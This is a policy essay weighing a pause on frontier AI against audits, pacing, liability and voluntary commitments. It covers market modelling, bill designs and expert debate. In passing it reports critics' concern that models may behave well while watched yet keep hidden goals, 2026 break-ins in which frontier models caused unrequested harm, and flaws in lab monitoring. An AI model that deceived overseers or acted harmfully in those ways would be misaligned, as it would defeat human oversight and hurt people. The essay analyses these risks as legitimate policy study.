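| After the first political response | 22% | 14% |
| After the second | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Where it settles | 24.7% | 15.1% |

In the right-hand column, the index recovers slightly when legislators back away from a pause. The recovery makes legislators less afraid, which raises the chance of a pause a little. Neither process continues indefinitely. For belief in a pause to reinforce itself without limit, each 1% fall in the index would have to raise the chance of a pause by at least 5 percentage points, and nothing in the events of 2026 suggests that legislators respond so strongly.

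The right-hand column better describes what to expect while Trump is in office, since the cases from 2008 and 2025 show how quickly a market fall can change votes and policies. The effects in the left-hand column would take longer to appear, because companies need a year or more to change what they build. Those effects could matter more after 2029 under a president who had promised a pause during the campaign, since companies would have had months of warning.

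Both effects are weak at the current odds of a pause. In the example, if the chance of a pause rises by one percentage point, the index falls by 0.2%, less than it moves on most days.

### Designs that would cost less

A pause that still allowed inference would be much easier to pass than a general shutdown, because AI companies would keep most of their current income. But it would create a larger overhang, because companies would keep buying chips that they could later use for training. Governments could limit this by monitoring how owners connected their chips, or by restricting training again if the jump in capabilities once training resumed looked dangerous.

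Honouring existing permits would protect companies that had already spent money and make lenders more confident of repayment. It would also encourage companies to rush for permits before the law passed. A legislature can prevent that by protecting only projects that had permits on the day it announced the bill. Lawmakers sometimes backdate tax changes to their announcement date for the same reason. But half of the capacity planned for 2027–28 is already under construction, so a moratorium that spared permitted sites would do little to slow AI for several years.

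A pause with a fixed end date would delay building less than an open-ended one, but only if investors believed the date. They might doubt it because Germany's three-month suspension of its oldest reactors became permanent. Congress could make the date more credible by requiring a new vote for any extension. Regulators would also have to be ready to resume approvals. Rystad's estimate of a 3-gigawatt delay in Texas assumes that agencies issue approvals about two months after a pause ends. If they took six to eight months, the delay would grow to about 7 gigawatts.

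A Texas Senate bill with 15 joint authors would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks from 1 September 2027. If it passes and meets Hinojosa's demands, developers will know when they can build again and what they must do to qualify, even without a promise from the governor.

If Congress paused training, it could later raise the legal limit on the size of training runs in stages instead of removing it all at once. If the limit doubled every four months after a two-year pause, developers would need about 13 months to reach a run nine times as large as the last one. Investors would have a timetable, and safety researchers could study each new generation of models before the next increase.

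## Is a pause a realistic route to safety?

A pause could make AI safer if every serious developer had to stop and safety researchers could keep working. The pauses most likely to pass would not meet both conditions. An American pause without China might let Chinese developers catch up within six months to a year or so, and the main bill in Congress could also halt some safety research. Compulsory audits would protect people from fewer dangers than a pause, but Congress is several times as likely to pass them.

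### The case for pausing now

People who want an immediate pause reason from three premises:

1. AI is becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to control it.
2. People may get no second chance after losing control of a sufficiently capable system.
3. Enough public pressure could persuade governments to stop.

The first premise has gained support inside the industry. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful.

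The Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies most on the second premise. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that "we have to get things right on the first sufficiently-critical try". Engineers can improve a bridge design after a collapse, but an AI that had taken control might not let anyone correct it.

Sceptics reply that such warnings have proved wrong before. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear that it would be used to produce spam and fake news. That model now looks primitive. A false alarm about a weak model is poor evidence about a much stronger one, but each false alarm makes campaigners less credible.

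To support the third premise, PauseAI points to earlier agreements. The Montreal Protocol banned a class of ozone-destroying chemicals in 197 countries, and emissions of such substances have fallen by more than 99%. About 60 countries have banned human cloning fully or partly, and nobody has verified a case. But manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals, and militaries didn't expect cloning to help them win wars. PauseAI also argues that AI should be easier to regulate because few companies would lobby against a pause and few workers would lose their jobs. That argument is much less convincing now that Anthropic alone is worth about $1.75 trillion.

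In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that if opponents of slowing down accept that humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, and still refuse to do so, then in those scenarios "our plan is to die". He wants governments to build the ability to stop if the evidence of danger gets stronger, but he doesn't conclude that they must stop today.

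An international system that could pause AI development would carry its own risks. Carlsmith worries most that it might concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He still thinks the ability to pause is worth building.

### The case for waiting until the danger is visible

Supporters of a later pause think that how much it achieves depends on its timing. In Scott Alexander's summary of the 2023 debate at Astral Codex Ten, they argue that if China were two years behind, the West should pause for slightly less than two years, just before AI became dangerous. On current estimates of the American lead, the same rule would allow a pause of six months to a year or so.

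In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he would pause AI development immediately if everyone shared his views. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, between 10% and 90% if developers built transformative AI soon. Since many people disagreed, he backed promises to stop under stated conditions, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can accept such a promise because they don't expect it to constrain them. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

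The best reply is that companies' promises to stop become harder to keep as the danger gets closer. Anthropic, for example, dropped its unilateral promise in February 2026. A law with the same conditions would be harder to abandon.

The danger that supporters of a later pause were waiting for may also have arrived. The Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in AI research persuaded Amodei that development should slow down. Anyone who still wants to wait should be able to say what further sign would change their mind.

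Karnofsky also thought some imperfect pauses would be better than others. He thought an American law against larger training runs would probably do good if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. He thought a pause by executive order would do harm if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement, but if they are right, a pause that Trump or his successor declared alone after an accident might be less valuable than a law with broad public support.

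### Would a pause harm safety research?

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that researchers make AI safer mainly by trying things on real models and correcting what goes wrong. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI to study, so they wrote theory and ran toy experiments. She thinks most of that work achieved little, and that a pause would again weaken the link between research and the newest models.

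She also expects a pause to favour careless developers. Those who worried least about safety would join labs in countries without a pause, or work illegally at home using chips abroad. Governments that had not joined the pause would try to overtake those that had. Legal labs would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

However, a pause would not have to stop experiments. In *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios*, a 2026 forum debate, one participant replies that researchers could keep working on existing models while the law limited how capable new ones could be. The existing models are far stronger than GPT-4, the model Belrose had in mind, so researchers would have more to study than in 2023.

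According to the same participant, knowing whether safety methods that work on one model also work on the next would settle much of the dispute. If they do, extra time with today's models is valuable; otherwise, a pause only postpones the problem. The participant asks whether several years of research on only GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could have produced methods that prevented the Hugging Face attack. Nobody knows, but researchers could test a version of this now by developing methods on an old model and trying them unchanged on a new one.

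Belrose's objection is stronger against the bill now before Congress than against an ideal pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Sanders and Casar bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune them. Safety researchers constantly fine-tune models, which means giving a finished model further training, for example to see whether they can remove a dangerous behaviour. Unless regulators exempted such work, the pause would stop some of the research it was meant to make time for.

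Her optimism about alignment has held up less well. She wrote in 2023 that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, and that ordinary training would almost surely make models less likely to secretly plan to harm people. Critics answered that training might teach a model to behave well in front of people while it kept other goals. The break-ins of 2026 show that frontier models can cause harm nobody asked for, though they don't prove that the critics were right about hidden goals. They also support her point about research, because nobody could have studied that behaviour in models too weak to show it.

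### Could a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argued in the 2023 debate that a temporary pause could last far longer than its supporters wanted. His examples, according to Alexander, were the halt to above-ground nuclear weapons testing, which countries later made permanent, and nuclear regulation that became so strict that American companies built almost no new plants for decades. Barnett feared that a long AI pause would either collapse, releasing a compute overhang, or require ever harsher international pressure to keep it in place. He was more open to licensing.

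David Manheim, who supports a regulatory pause, replied that governments would not keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. That offers little reassurance if people can't agree on when AI has become safe. Alexander thinks the pause would end eventually, because better chips and methods would let people train advanced AI on ordinary computers. When he assumed drastic restrictions on computing power, he could push a forecast of transformative AI back from 2040 to 2070 at most.

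Alexander would still regret a delay that long. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thinks that without AI humanity has a better than even chance of dying out or declining steeply within a century. These guesses explain why he can support a short, well-designed pause and oppose a permanent one.

Belrose suggests that the global government needed to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny. Alexander calls such fears silly, because the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign or don't comply. Both could be right, depending on what the pause covers. Limiting a few thousand large data centres would require inspectors, but extending the limits to home computers would require much more intrusive enforcement.

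Carlsmith favors a system that checks safety at each new level of capability and gives developers a realistic way to pass, so that safety doesn't rely on one long pause. Such a system could still halt development for years, but it would have a procedure for restarting it.

### Leicht's prediction, eight months on

In March 2026, a week after Sanders introduced the data-centre moratorium, Leicht predicted in *Press Play To Continue* that the pause movement would probably fail and leave AI politics worse than before. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, addresses people who already fear catastrophe and asks whether a pause campaign helps them.

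He expects an alliance of left-wing and right-wing populists to attract attention but not the votes of 60 senators. Moderates would condemn the pause because that would be an easy way to show they aren't against technology. If the alliance did win, safety campaigners would be among its weakest members. Congress might keep the measures that hurt technology companies and drop the limits on internal development, or promise to negotiate a treaty later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, so he considers partial success worse than failure.

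His prediction that a pause would not pass has been right so far, since both versions of the superintelligence bill are still in committee. But it was an easy prediction, because Republicans controlled Congress all year and Congress didn't pass a milder frontier safety law either.

Leicht was partly right about moderates. Some Democrats attacked the moratorium within hours, and Amodei rejects a pause while asking for a slowdown. Leicht expected this sort of distancing. But he also wrote that the movement had no friendly moderates who shared its aims and wanted gentler means. Amodei's pacing plan is a good example of that moderate position, and his main rivals endorsed it in some form.

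November's ballot measures support Leicht's view of what a broad anti-AI alliance can agree on. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive data-centre measures passed, a lower count than Mollman's 40 out of 41. Landes attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. None of those measures would stop a company from training a dangerous model in an existing building.

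There is little sign yet that the pause campaign has damaged milder proposals. Leicht's own plan begins with transparency and whistleblower protection, moves on to independent assessment, and adds narrow rules where assessors find problems. Six companies have since promised to hire outside auditors, and Purser is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago. The Hugging Face attack and the warnings from inside the labs probably did more to advance audits than the campaign did.

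The main test of Leicht's warning will come in 2027. His *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* forecast in January 2026 that Congress would have a brief chance to make policy after the midterms, before the presidential primaries brought chaos. If an audit bill fails in that period because members see it as a step towards a ban, his warning will be much more credible than it is now.

### When is "it will never pass" a good argument?

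Low odds alone are a poor reason to drop a proposal. What matters is how far a campaign changes those odds, and what else it changes. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and an audit law would cut it by 1 point. A campaign makes a pause *a* points more likely and changes the chance of an audit law by *b* points. Leaving aside any overlap between the two laws, the campaign lowers the risk overall if

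5*a* + *b* > 0

If the campaign raises the chance of a pause by 2 percentage points, it does more good than harm as long as it lowers the chance of audits by less than 10 points. This limit doesn't depend on how likely a pause was to begin with.

Leicht's fear of a badly designed pause is therefore more serious than the claim that Congress will never pass one. Suppose half the pauses Congress might adopt would cut the risk by 5 points, and the other half would backfire and add 3. A pause would then cut the risk by only 1 point on average, and the same campaign would do more harm than good if it made audits more than 2 points less likely. If most achievable pauses would backfire, a more successful campaign would do more damage.

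Low odds also matter when a campaign uses money, staff or political favours that could go elsewhere. PauseAI tells people to "try it anyways" even if they think a pause is unlikely, but makes an exception for anyone with a better strategy. That exception may cover a congressional aide who could finish an audit bill this spring, but probably not a retired teacher who wants to join a protest.

Carlsmith points out that a prediction that governments won't pause can help make itself true when each country assumes its rival will race. The odds of a pause can also jump after a shocking accident, and Congress would then need a carefully drafted bill that already exists. This is a good reason to work on a proposal that would fail today, as long as the work improves the proposal and doesn't only publicise it.

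### Do demands for a ban help or hurt milder bills?

Campaigners often hope that a radical demand will make a moderate one look reasonable. One commenter on *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* describes PauseAI as an "outrider" that can widen the range of policies people will consider. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. A radical demand can also reduce support for moderate ones if people judge the whole movement by its most extreme members.

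*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate. In the animal rights experiment, each participant first read about a campaign group. Its aim was either moderate (better conditions on factory farms) or radical (no use of animals at all), and it used either peaceful marches or tactics such as blocking traffic and throwing blood on delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

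In both experiments, people supported the moderate group slightly more, by about 0.14 standard deviations, if the first group had used radical tactics. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time. A radical aim did not measurably change support for the moderate group, but it greatly reduced support for the group that held it.

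Most pause campaigners combine a radical aim with ordinary tactics such as marches and lobbying, so the experiments give little reason to expect that demanding a ban would help or hurt milder AI rules. The experiments also measured public opinion within minutes, not votes in Congress over several months. Simpson and colleagues note that showing people two groups in quick succession may favour the positive effect, and that opponents in real politics can link moderates to radicals.

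Some polls have found majorities in favor of a pause, so the public may not see one as radical. If legislators do, a campaign for a pause could lose allies in Congress while gaining them outside it.

Research on climate protest suggests that a group can lose popularity and still help its cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which extreme protests lowered support for the activists but, in the second experiment, raised concern about climate change compared with moderate protests. However, the participants already knew about climate change, and a person who first hears of AI risk from a protester blocking the road might react differently.

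Co-sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act is a rough check on whether calls for a ban drive legislators away from audits. The Act had five co-sponsors when Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, by WLRN's count, and 11 by mid-November. Sanders and Casar published their bill between those dates, so it evidently didn't scare everyone away. Obernolte may still abandon the FRONTIER Act, but Lau and colleagues link that risk to Lori Trahan's changes to it, not to the demand for a ban.

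The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that potential presidential candidates also published their own AI plans in September. They were responding to the same alarm that had produced the ban bill, so nobody can tell whether the bill itself encouraged them.

### What the alternatives protect against

| Policy | Where it helps most | Main weakness | Prospects |
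|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on frontier training | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to detect or control | Leaves existing models running; rivals may not join | 5–12% chance in the US before 2029 |
| Audits with power to suspend | Dangers that testers can find in time | Testers may miss a danger or find it too late | 50–70% for audits, tests or reporting rules; 10–20% that an emergency order is used |
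| Pacing | Sudden jumps when AI builds better AI | No agreed speed; rivals may not join | Company leaders support it, but Trump opposes a slowdown |
| Liability | Accidents a company can afford to pay for | Fails for disasters bigger than the company | Some support from both parties |
| Voluntary commitments | Problems that companies already want to fix | Companies can withdraw | Already in place |

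Audits and emergency powers are the strongest of the measures that could pass soon. Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which the company then worked to fix. An emergency suspension power would let the government act if a company refused to fix such weaknesses. But under the FRONTIER Act, officials would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a model might become dangerous before anyone had a test that could provide that evidence. A pause would protect people in that case because it doesn't require anyone to identify the danger first.

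Pacing AI development would give auditors more time to keep up. In AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Nick Reese, a former homeland security official, suggests judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. Regulators can do that for aircraft because they have decades of accident records. AI companies release a new kind of system every few months, so a good record with the last one is weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

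Liability works without officials having to choose a safe speed, because a company that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to prevent it. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1.75 trillion could cover at most about 17% of it, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability would therefore give developers too little reason to avoid the very worst outcomes.

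Companies can start making voluntary commitments at once. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) urges AI leaders to look for solutions within their own companies instead of leaving the problem to politicians. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for a law before improving safety. But competition weakens voluntary commitments, because a company that keeps its promise can lose customers to one that doesn't.

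These policies can support one another. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Reports and audits would also give a government the evidence it needs to start and later end a conditional pause.

Bargaining could still remove the parts of a bill that matter most for catastrophic risk. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. In that framework, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. A law could do all of that without reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

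### Facts, values and changed minds

Manheim concluded after the 2023 debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and he thought most pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe. The factual questions include whether safety methods carry over to stronger models, whether China would comply and whether auditors can detect hidden dangers, though some of these may not be answered in time.

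The decision to delay depends most on values when the benefits of a delay are modest. Carlsmith uses a simple model in which safe superintelligence would end ordinary deaths and protect humanity from other catastrophes. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that a non-AI catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or engineered pandemic, permanently ruins humanity's future.

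Suppose one more year of research would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%, a cut of half a percentage point. Someone who cared only about people alive today would reject the delay, because for them a year's wait is as bad as a 0.75-point increase in risk. Someone who cared mainly about future generations would accept it, because for them the wait is only as bad as a 0.1-point increase. If the research cut the risk by 2 points, both would wait. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a well-run pause would easily pass such a test, but later years might not, once researchers had solved the easier problems.

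People also differ over how much power they would give governments to prevent a disaster. Two people could agree that a worldwide pause had a 5% chance of leading to tyranny and a 10% chance of preventing extinction, and still disagree about whether to risk it.

Opinion inside the industry has changed considerably since 2023, when Manheim was surprised to meet participants who doubted that AI posed serious risks. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. One of them, DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

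Not everyone has moved towards a pause. The 2023 debate persuaded Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued. Leicht's case is political, and he is willing to accept the campaigners' view of the danger for the sake of argument. Even Trump, who dismissed the danger in September, was talking about guardrails by November.
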